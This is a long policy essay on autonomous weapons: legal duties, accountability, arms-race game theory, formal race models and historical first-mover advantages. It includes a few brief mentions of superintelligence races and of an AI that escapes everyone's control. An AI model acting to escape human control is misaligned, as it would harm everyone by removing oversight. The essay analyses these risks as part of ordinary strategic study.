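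The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage, and to take precautions. Morgan and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross and others believe these duties bind human decision-makers, not weapons. On this reading, a commander may use a machine to carry out an attack but cannot pass these duties on to it.

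The rule on excessive harm, known as proportionality, is the hardest to write into software because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, two unlike things whose balance keeps changing. Destroying a bridge may offer a military advantage at dawn but none by noon, once the enemy's tanks have crossed it. A weapon launched at dawn with fixed instructions might still attack the bridge and the people on it.

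The American, British and Russian governments argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. They hold that an officer who sets the area, the time and the permitted targets has made the judgement the law requires. This reading is reasonable for a munition that flies for ten minutes over a tank battle. It becomes weaker the longer and more widely a weapon searches, because the officer knows less in advance about the attack it will eventually make.

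Some advocates go further and argue that machines could make war more humane. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a commentary from September 2026, summarises their argument that machines do not tire, feel rage or want revenge. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, refusing to use them would need a strong justification. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence institute in Hawaii, warns that leaders who hold back can end up accepting "foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety". But it also distinguishes technical performance from ethical judgement, and a weapon's low error rate does not settle who should be held responsible for its errors.

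Nobody can punish a machine, and when many people have shaped a decision, Goldfarb and Lindsay fear that "everyone is responsible, and no one is". The usual solution is to hold the commander responsible, as with any other weapon. Annett and Giordano recommend this, as does Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general whom the RAND team interviewed.

Holding a commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does works well if she knew the risk and took it. But if the weapon did something that neither she nor its designers could have expected, blaming her would be unfair and blaming them would be difficult. Accountability therefore depends on testing, because it is hard to fairly blame a commander for a failure rate that nobody measured.

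### Whether ethical limits are a military weakness

The United States could be at a disadvantage if China and Russia accept fewer limits on military AI than it does. The Air Force asked RAND whether any of the three countries had ethical or cultural limits that an opponent could exploit. Morgan and colleagues did the research between October 2017 and September 2018, interviewing 29 experts, surveying about 2,500 Americans online and studying Chinese and Russian writing on military AI. The Pentagon cleared the work for release in March 2020.

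The researchers found no "specific exploitable weaknesses" in any of the three countries. China and Russia did not appear to share American ethical concerns, but their leaders had practical reasons for keeping people in control. No government wants weapons that an enemy can hack or that behave unpredictably, and the researchers thought these risks might worry Beijing and Moscow more than most, given their preference for centralised command.

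The survey suggests why American objections to autonomous weapons might not be much of a handicap. Almost 70% of respondents objected to missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation. But 67% accepted American use of autonomous weapons when the question described an enemy who was winning a battle with them, and 40% did when the enemy was winning without them. Many Americans would apparently drop the requirement for human authorisation once an opponent took advantage of it, so the requirement may not survive a serious war.

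This is weak evidence for a broad conclusion. The respondents were paid online volunteers answering hypothetical questions, and the team had no comparable survey of Chinese or Russian opinion. The research is also eight years old and predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and today's AI. The team recommended a human in the loop for most lethal systems, but also wanted American forces to be able to match an enemy who switched to full autonomy.

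Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that enemies will exploit an AI-enabled force by confronting it with more morally difficult targets. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest that machines should need human confirmation near hospitals, but an enemy who learned of this rule would park armoured vehicles there. Removing the human check would not solve this, because the law protects the patients whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

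### What faster wars and better machines change

Advocates of speed respond to the whole military argument by saying that human judgement will be worth less as engagements get shorter and machines improve. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, predicted in 2025 that AI agents would win "before technologically inferior forces even grasp that the game is under way", according to Project Ploughshares. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, has asked what the United States would do if its rivals' machines made worse decisions than people but made them faster.

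Scharre takes Work's question seriously, but he points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI does not make missiles or tanks move much faster. He imagines a future exchange of missiles lasting several hours and a ground invasion taking at least days. Only a conflict in cyberspace might unfold in minutes. The argument from speed is therefore strong for cyber defence and for stopping incoming missiles, where even the directive allows machines to act under supervision, but weak for deciding whether to attack a city, which targets to strike next week, or when to stop.

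Progress in AI does more to weaken the case for human control. In 2015 Scharre wrote that machines would remain brittle "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks, and those advances have happened. By 2023 he was saying that the pace of progress continued to surprise him. The best models of late 2026 can reason through unfamiliar problems in science, mathematics and software, often with little help. The claim that machines cannot cope with anything new is therefore no longer enough to justify human control.

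The shortage of data is a more lasting objection. Scharre expects AI to do best where developers have good data and a clear measure of success, as with self-driving cars. Nobody has such data for a surprise nuclear attack, so nobody can check whether a system meant to predict one is reliable. A more capable model might well predict better, but its users would still be unable to prove it. Officers have no experience of such attacks either, so the lack of data is a reason to distrust confident predictions from both people and machines.

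Machines can also imitate judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, the weighing of outcomes. *The Prompt War* (2025) examined what makes AI models choose military intervention. Public support at home and the chance of victory had the most influence, while military deaths, civilian deaths and international condemnation had roughly half as much. Newer models may weigh these factors differently, and developers could probably train one to copy a particular commander's priorities. Her reason for keeping the decision would then be that her government gave her the authority to make it and can hold her to account. Sparrow, who expects machines to take over much of battlefield command, still would not let one decide to start a war.

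## The case that racing leaves every side less safe

The arguments for speed and for human judgement both concern what makes one force stronger. A third view is based on how rivals respond. Its proponents argue that each power may have good reasons to field autonomous weapons sooner, but all of them may end up in more danger than if they had moved more slowly.

### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to protect them, so they arm themselves, and their neighbours cannot be sure what the weapons are for. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that much of what a state does to make itself safer therefore makes other states less safe. Those states may arm in response, and the first state will then have spent more money without becoming safer.

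Frightening a rival may deter an attack, but in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that the problem is how the rival responds. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither side a significant advantage.

Jervis finds the security dilemma weaker when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. A Patriot battery is easy to recognise as defensive, but most armed drones are harder to classify. A drone that patrols a border can also attack across it, and a software update can let a drone that relied on a pilot to choose its targets find and attack them on its own.

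Testing is even harder to observe. A rival can count the drones at a parade or an airfield, but it cannot see how many trials they passed, so each side has to guess how thoroughly the other tests. A planner who expects the rival to cut its trials short has a reason to shorten their own, and the rival's planners can think the same way.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose between fully testing their autonomous weapons and rushing them into service. The table shows one state's payoff from each combination of choices, and its rival faces the same payoffs. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

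| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests** | 3 | 1 |
| **State rushes** | 4 | 2 |

If its rival tests, a state gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If its rival rushes, it gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. Rushing is better in both cases, so both states rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Jervis used to analyse when states cooperate. A promise to test would not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

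If the lone rusher's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because rushed weapons often fail or because the rival soon copies them, testing becomes the better reply to a rival who tests, since 3 is more than 2.5. Rushing is still the better reply to a rival who rushes, so mutual testing and mutual rushing are both stable. Which one occurs depends on what each state believes about the other.

If *p* is the chance that the rival tests, testing brings 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 2*p*. Rushing brings 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Testing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. So a state that would much prefer mutual testing will still rush if it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will test.

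Other changes can make testing easier to sustain. Jervis expects more cooperation when being exploited does less harm, when mutual cooperation brings greater benefits, and when mutual hostility does more harm. In this game, raising the lone tester's payoff from 1 to 1.5 lowers the confidence a state needs from 67% to 50%. Either raising the value of mutual testing or lowering the value of mutual rushing by half a point has the same effect.

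Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this second kind of game a trust dilemma. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be one, because the side that pulled ahead might provoke a war before finishing the system or lose control of it afterwards. With drones, the payoff for a side that rushes alone depends on more ordinary matters, such as how well a hastily built weapon works and how long the first-mover advantage lasts.

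Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to trust the other's testing. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, thought Russia and China were likely to field systems that had been tested less rigorously than American ones. A Chinese planner who reads Hegseth's list of "blockers", which includes testing, could reasonably expect the same of the United States.

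### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, presents the best-known formal model of such a race. It models a race to build the first very powerful AI, but also proposes the same model for other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind which team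 succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for safety levels that no team would want to change on its own. In the simplest case, there are *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its project is now slightly more dangerous. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*). If this value is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

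This formula gives three of the model's main results. Safety falls as enmity grows and as more teams join, and it rises when capability matters more than corner-cutting. The table applies the full set of formulas to a few cases. In the first three rows, capability ranges from 0 to 2, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
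|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, full enmity | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, full enmity, capability from 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The chance of disaster rises from left to right in every row, so the teams would be safer knowing less. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong ones take more care. The strongest team still wins, so a very dangerous winner emerges only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the next team. With full enmity, its safety level can equal its lead, because a rival that dropped all precautions would then only draw level. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.4 and leaves a 60% chance of disaster, however capable both teams are. Public knowledge is safer than private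 knowledge only when enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

Advocates of racing can find support here, since a bigger lead allows more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about superintelligence in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed China would not start a war to stop the leader, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. The second assumption matters for weapons too. A lead gives a government time to test them thoroughly, but a government that regards testing as an obstacle may use that time to extend its lead instead.

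In the original model, the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If a state's score, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level, the first state's chance of winning is exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]. The race's decisiveness, *m*, measures how much a small lead counts. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, about 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

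More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is tempting only if it is likely to change who wins. The danger of openness also depends on how decisive the race is. In the model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close compete recklessly. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the recklessness outweighs the restraint only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes everyone safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study, finds that a state that is behind will often leave a risky technology alone until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable.

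The missile race of the 1950s shows how bad information can drive an arms race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the race, but the Soviet government was bluffing and had little wish to disclose anything.

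Two extensions of the model are relevant to autonomous weapons. If the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. And a democracy that would be careful when racing another democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy that is less concerned about disasters.

### Where the models fit weapons badly

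Every team in the original model gets zero after a disaster, no matter who caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes the disaster harms all competitors equally. That is reasonable for an AI that escapes everyone's control or an engineered virus that spreads around the world, but a faulty drone mainly harms the force that uses it and the people nearby.

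Under the original payoffs of the two-state game, rushing was always better. If rushing also causes an extra loss, the better choice depends on who bears it. If the loss falls only on the state that rushed, any loss greater than 1 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. But if the loss falls on both states as soon as either one rushes, a state that is sure its rival will rush gains nothing by holding back, however large the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to human-level AI, reaches a similar result, in which players race regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

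For most weapons, the better starting point is a model such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who skip safety procedures move faster but bear the risk themselves. Even this model overstates how much of the risk they bear. When a drone strikes the wrong house abroad, much of the harm falls on civilians who belong to neither of the competing forces, and a government that cares little about them has less reason to test its weapons.

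The race models assume a disaster that would hurt every side. That assumption does fit weapons whose faults could start a war, such as an armed vessel patrolling near a rival's fleet, and the models are most useful for thinking about those weapons.

Competition in weapons also differs from the race in the models because neither side wins permanently. A force that is second this year can be first the next. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that states building a new fighter jet or tank would cut many corners on safety, because coming second would be only slightly worse than winning. Advocates of speed who expect autonomy to transform war would say that it is a far bigger prize than a new tank. If they are right, the danger the models describe is also greater.

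The scoring rule is the other weak point because it subtracts safety from performance, as if each precaution made the technology worse. Some precautions, such as testing, can also make a weapon more effective.

### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre thinks politicians and journalists are wrong to call military competition in AI an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term to rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in arms races at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Bloomberg Government, a research service, found $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total. That is too little to make military spending grow at the rates Wallace gave for arms races.

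That figure now looks out of date. The administration has requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, about eleven times as much, although the request covers far more than research. Adding that amount to the 2020 budget in a single year would have raised military spending by almost 8%, which is above the range Wallace considers normal but below the level he counts as an arms race. His definition also requires a similar surge by the other side.

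Scharre's second objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. An essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly calls AI a software tool and the contest over it largely commercial. Both are right about AI as a whole, but the objection is much weaker for autonomous weapons, which states buy to use against one another.

More recently, Scharre has spoken of an "adoption competition", a phrase that shifts attention from what countries spend to how well they use the technology. This is consistent with his 2021 argument, but the danger remains, because a force that wants to adopt something first has as much reason to shorten trials as one that wants to outspend its rival.

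Scharre accepts this danger and calls it a "race to the bottom" on safety. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called a vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. Because the deadline came from the budget, not a rival, the case is good evidence that haste leads to deaths, but it offers little evidence of how much foreign competition adds to that haste.

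The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to get from the initial concept to an operational deployment. A programme can therefore be both hasty and slow, so the Pentagon's slowness is not evidence that it tests too much.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider it plausible that wartime pressure leads to hasty deployment of AI, but they call this "highly conditional" because commanders also want reliable and predictable systems. Scharre recognises this preference too, but he points out that armed forces tolerate many accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in non-combat accidents between 2006 and 2020, almost a third of all deaths in the services.

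### Whether dropping safeguards brings security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the belief that a country becomes safer by removing rules that slow its AI industry. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it promises a lasting technological lead, faster innovation and greater national security. He considers all three promises false, and argues that when every country makes the same sacrifice, all become more vulnerable. He writes about AI in general, so his evidence needs checking before it is applied to weapons.

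Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such rapid copying is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to win a lasting lead once and then restore the safeguards. It is less of a problem for Hegseth, who wants a continuous series of short leads. A force that is a few months ahead whenever war breaks out has some advantage, and rivals may need longer to match its trained units and drone factories than its software.

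Abiri's case on innovation is less convincing. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But some military rules cause delays and add little safety, such as the repeated software approvals that Courtney describes. A more modest version of his argument is easier to defend, because a review he cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness.

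On security, he warns of cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. These dangers come mostly from general AI models that many people can use, so they do not show that a country with poorly tested drones is less secure than one that waited. Peter Quaranto makes a military version of the argument in a 2026 essay for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, warning that a winner-takes-all approach will be very expensive and could make conflicts and calamities more likely. He offers this as a reason for caution and does not try to measure the risk.

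Critics of restraint reply that one country cannot stop a race by leaving it. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told senators in a written statement that halting American progress in AI was impossible and would be a mistake. She argued that a halt would leave China with a much more powerful military, perhaps able to operate at a tempo the United States could not match. She wrote that the Pentagon needs to "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI.

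Her reply is correct if the first version of the two-state game describes the world. A state that tests alone gets 1 instead of 2, and its rival rushes anyway. In the second version, restraint can change the rival's behaviour, because a rival that becomes confident the other side is testing does better by testing too. Whether one side's restraint is futile therefore depends on how much a lone rusher gains and whether the rival can see the restraint.

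The case also depends on whether the rival is racing. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this is one of four assumptions that usually lie behind calls to race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Their doubt does not apply to drones and other autonomous weapons, which China is certainly pursuing.

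Flournoy's argument is much stronger against giving up autonomous weapons than against testing them. She asks for *responsible* AI, and in 2020 she co-led a study of how the Pentagon could improve its testing of AI. Scharre also wants the United States to stay in the competition, but he wants it to test its own systems properly, be open about how it does so, and spend visibly on safety research, since rivals are more likely to believe a commitment that costs money. The United States could do all of this without Chinese or Russian consent. He also advises governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, because a rival that believes them has a reason to cut its own trials short.

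## Whether the first to field autonomy keeps an advantage

In the two-state game, a state's gain from rushing alone depends partly on how long its lead lasts. A lead in autonomous weapons lasts only if rivals cannot copy the weapons quickly, early use gives the first force data or skill that others cannot get another way, and countermeasures such as jammers and interceptors come slowly. The histories of battleships, tanks and aircraft carriers show that one of these conditions often fails, and that someone other than the inventor often gains most.

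### Battleships, tanks and aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. She could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while other battleships could fire four, and could steam at almost 21 knots, compared with their usual 15 to 18. Abbatiello (2016), in *Dreadnought, HMS*, writes that the ship made all other battleships obsolete, and most of the best ones were British. According to The National Interest's *This One Battleship Changed Naval Warfare Forever*, Britain's lead of 25 first-class battleships became a lead of one dreadnought.

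Gilli and Gilli (2019) recount in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that Germany copied the design in three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and its builders had little more than a decade of experience with warships. At Jutland in 1916, the two fleets' gunnery was almost equally accurate, with hit rates of 2.45% for the British and 2.3% for the Germans.

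Britain still had more of the new ships when war came in 1914, by 29 to 17, because it had outspent Germany. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, describes how the British government raised taxes to pay for a massive building programme, while German politics made new revenue hard to find. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, had wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He fell short, with 26 to Britain's 45, including ships under construction.

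Britain's old fleet was probably about to lose its value even without the *Dreadnought*, because the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning similar ships. Critics have still blamed Admiral Fisher, who led the project, for throwing away Britain's old lead. But by moving first, he gained about three years on the US Navy, which completed its first two ships of this kind in early 1910.

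Tanks were easier to build. Gilli and Gilli note that car makers of the time could produce them with their existing factories and skills. Britain first used tanks on the Somme in September 1916, but about a third of the 49 available never reached their starting positions. German troops learned to stop them with field guns and armour-piercing bullets. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 British tanks broke through the German lines, but a German counter-attack won back most of the ground within weeks.

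Germany built only about 20 tanks of its own in that war, and the Treaty of Versailles then forbade it to have any. Yet in May 1940 it used tanks far better than France and Britain, which had pioneered them. Those two countries together had more tanks, many with thicker armour and better guns, but the French had spread most of theirs among the infantry, and many lacked radios. The German army gave almost every tank a radio and concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers. With support from the air, these divisions reached the English Channel in ten days.

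Britain also invented the aircraft carrier, in 1918. Horowitz (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies transformed naval warfare by using carriers as mobile airfields that could attack without battleships.

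Few countries could follow them. A carrier needs aircraft that can land on it and a large crew who can launch, recover, refuel and arm them on a moving deck. Germany launched a carrier in 1938 and never finished it. China commissioned its first in 2012, using a hull it had bought from Ukraine. But a rival that cannot copy a weapon may still find a way to make it less useful. *The Imitation Game*, by Liou, Musgrave and Daniel, points out that China had countered American naval strength by other means for decades before it had a carrier.

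### Money, organisation and know-how

Horowitz (2010) proposes a general explanation, adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. To adopt an innovation, a force needs the money to buy or build it and the ability to change its recruiting, training and operations. Rich states gain most from innovations whose main obstacle is cost. Where the main difficulty is reorganising, newer or more flexible forces can overtake the leaders, because officers find it hard to argue for upheaval in a force that is already winning.

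The table applies this reasoning to the three historical weapons and to two forms of autonomy.

| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships | Very high | Small | Britain, which could build the most |
| Tanks | Moderate | Great | Germany, in 1940 |
| Aircraft carriers | Very high | Great | The United States and, for a time, Japan |
| Cheap drones with terminal guidance | Low | Moderate | Probably many states and armed groups |
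| Large autonomous formations | High | Great | Not yet known |

Organisational capacity is difficult to measure before a war. When Horowitz applied his theory to suicide bombing, he used a terrorist group's age to measure its rigidity. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would have been a better measure. Without an agreed measure, analysts can easily decide after a war that the winner must have been the more flexible side. The theory is more useful for identifying what a force has to change than for predicting who will win.

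Gilli and Gilli argue that copying the best weapons takes know-how as well as money and organisation. They say weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that copying them is now harder, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software code, while the F-35 uses 5.6 million.

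A country that steals a design still needs the laboratories, test sites and experienced engineers to turn it into a working weapon, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to produce them. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. The United States once found that it could no longer make a material used in its nuclear warheads, because there were few records and almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

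Their main modern example is the F-22 stealth fighter. They judged in 2019 that China's equivalent was still inferior after twenty years of work. However, an opinion article in The Spectator, *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities*, argues that China has caught up with the West and even surpassed it. If that is true of fighters, a lack of know-how delayed China by a few decades but did not stop it from catching up.

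In his review of Gilli and Gilli's argument, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley thought it was unfair to compare *Dreadnought* with stealth aircraft because the ship's designers mostly recombined existing technology, while stealth required new research. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that shipbuilding was the aerospace industry of its day, and that the F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft. Farley's distinction matters for autonomy even if they are right about the F-22. A cheap drone with terminal guidance combines commercial motors, cameras and chips with published image-recognition software, so a rival needs little special knowledge to build one.

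### What rivals can copy quickly

Horowitz expected a first mover's advantage in military AI to be short if companies developed the technology for civilian customers, because it would spread quickly, and to last longer if it came from purely military research, which is harder for rivals to copy. So far, much of it has come from companies. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, find that general-purpose AI models have made military AI affordable for smaller states, which can license models they could not build. Even armed groups can obtain published models.

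Farley also pointed out that Gilli and Gilli said little about the arms trade. Russia, for example, bought the Shahed long-range attack drone from Iran and then set up its own production, so it did not have to work out how to build one from scratch. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, however, Gilli and Gilli apply their argument about tacit knowledge to the next generation of advanced drones, for which a stolen blueprint would be of limited use.

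Combat data spread more slowly than software because a force can keep its recordings secret. But a force has to fight to get these data, so being first to field a weapon in peacetime does not provide them. The United States or China could field thousands of autonomous drones now and learn only from exercises, while Ukraine and Russia learn from combat every day. Combat data also become less useful when conditions change. Both sides in Ukraine change their equipment and tactics within weeks, and software trained to find armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields may be poor at finding ships in the Pacific.

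Skill spreads when people move or allies share it. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. They also report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train with drones. The attacks had multiplied before those reports, so the training cannot explain the rise. Kempkey and colleagues also stress that human skill has spread to date, but knowledge of AI has not. Still, if criminals can acquire such skill, a major power can too.

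Factories and trained units take longest to build. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, and no state can build the capacity to make that many in the first weeks of a war. A large stockpile is a poor substitute because the enemy may learn to jam or deceive the drones before they are used. A force is better off with factories that can change what they make and units that practise with each new version. Similarly, Britain's shipyards and tax revenue protected its naval lead over Germany for longer than *Dreadnought*'s design did.

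Countermeasures may also come faster against autonomous weapons than they did against battleships. If an enemy finds a paint pattern or decoy that fools one drone, it will fool every drone running the same software. A whole fleet could become much less effective in a day and stay that way until engineers update the software.

Horowitz raises the possibility that swarms of uncrewed machines will make large conventional ships and aircraft look costly and obsolete. The United States has more to lose from this than any other country, as Britain had when it launched *Dreadnought* in 1906. Holding back would protect American forces only if rivals held back too, and they are not. But Horowitz also warns that the United States could repeat Britain's experience with the aircraft carrier by inventing the technology and then watching others use it better. Buying the machines sooner would do little to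 prevent that if the services kept fighting as before.

### The comparison with the first nuclear power

Bondar and Mande expect a much more durable advantage. They write that the United States gained a strategic lead lasting a generation by getting nuclear weapons first. They think the first country to build the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates many drones and weapons, will gain a comparable lead because it can act faster and on a larger scale.

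The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949, and Soviet spies helped to end it. The United States stayed ahead in numbers for much longer, but it did so by building more bombs, bombers and missiles. The monopoly also did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had any nuclear weapons.

An orchestration layer would be easier for a rival to match than a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which require huge, conspicuous plants, while software needs no comparably scarce ingredient. An enemy can also jam the radio links the layer depends on, break into its computers or feed it false reports. One nuclear weapon can destroy a city, whereas better coordination somewhat raises a force's chance of success in each of thousands of small engagements.

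Ukraine already has such a layer, called Delta, so it offers a direct test. Bondar and Mande report that Russian military theorists regard Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage. Yet Delta has not decided the war, and Russia is urgently building its own version, called Svod. Russian drone units also use Glaz/Groza, a system that civilians developed. Ukraine might have done much worse without Delta, so the lead may well have been valuable, but it does not look likely to last a generation.

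Gilli and Gilli provide the best argument that a lead could last. Combining hundreds of types of machine in one system is the kind of problem they consider hardest to copy, and Delta incorporates years of soldiers' requests that no outsider could reconstruct from its code. A lead of several years is therefore plausible. It may be shorter if the rival can build from scratch, as Bondar and Mande say Ukraine did, without connecting decades of older equipment.

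*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its enemies in conventional war, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could also defeat their nuclear forces. It puts next-generation drones in the first category. Even a country with a long lead and the world's best orchestration layer would therefore still have to fear Russian or Chinese nuclear missiles.

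They do think that superintelligence could bring a strategic monopoly, because it would speed up all later military innovation. The lead could then keep renewing itself, unlike the leads that came from older weapons. But a country would gain this lead through AI research, and wouldn't need to field autonomous weapons early to get it.

### Why a short lead can be dangerous

A temporary military advantage can still decide a war that ends before the other side adapts. France signed an armistice six weeks after Germany attacked in 1940, before its army could reorganise. Germany used similar methods against the Soviet Union the next year, but the Soviets had space to retreat and time to adapt. Japan also failed to win before its early advantage ran out. Its six best carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but it lost four of them at Midway six months later, and the United States then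 built more than a dozen large carriers that Japan could not match.

A state can use this kind of advantage only by attacking while the advantage lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning a war at 100, losing at 0 and continued peace at 60, and that fighting subtracts 20 whether it wins or loses. If surprise gives it a 70% chance of winning, attacking is worth 70 − 20, or 50. If it waits, its rival has a chance *q* of attacking first, which would leave the government with a 30% chance of winning. That war would be worth 30 − 20, or 10, so waiting is worth 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*), or 60 − 50*q*. Attacking is better if *q* is above 20%.

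The table gives the same threshold for other situations.

| What the government expects | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Attack is better if the chance of a later war is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an advantage | 50% | 50% | Never better |
| Its own lead will last | 70% | 70% | Never better |
| Its own lead will fade | 70% | 50% | 33% |
| Its rival will gain a lasting lead | 50% | 30% | 60% |
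| Whichever side attacks first gains | 70% | 30% | 20% |

A state with a lasting lead has no reason to hurry, but a rival that sees the lead coming may want to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, so the prospect of a rival's gain does not make war inevitable.

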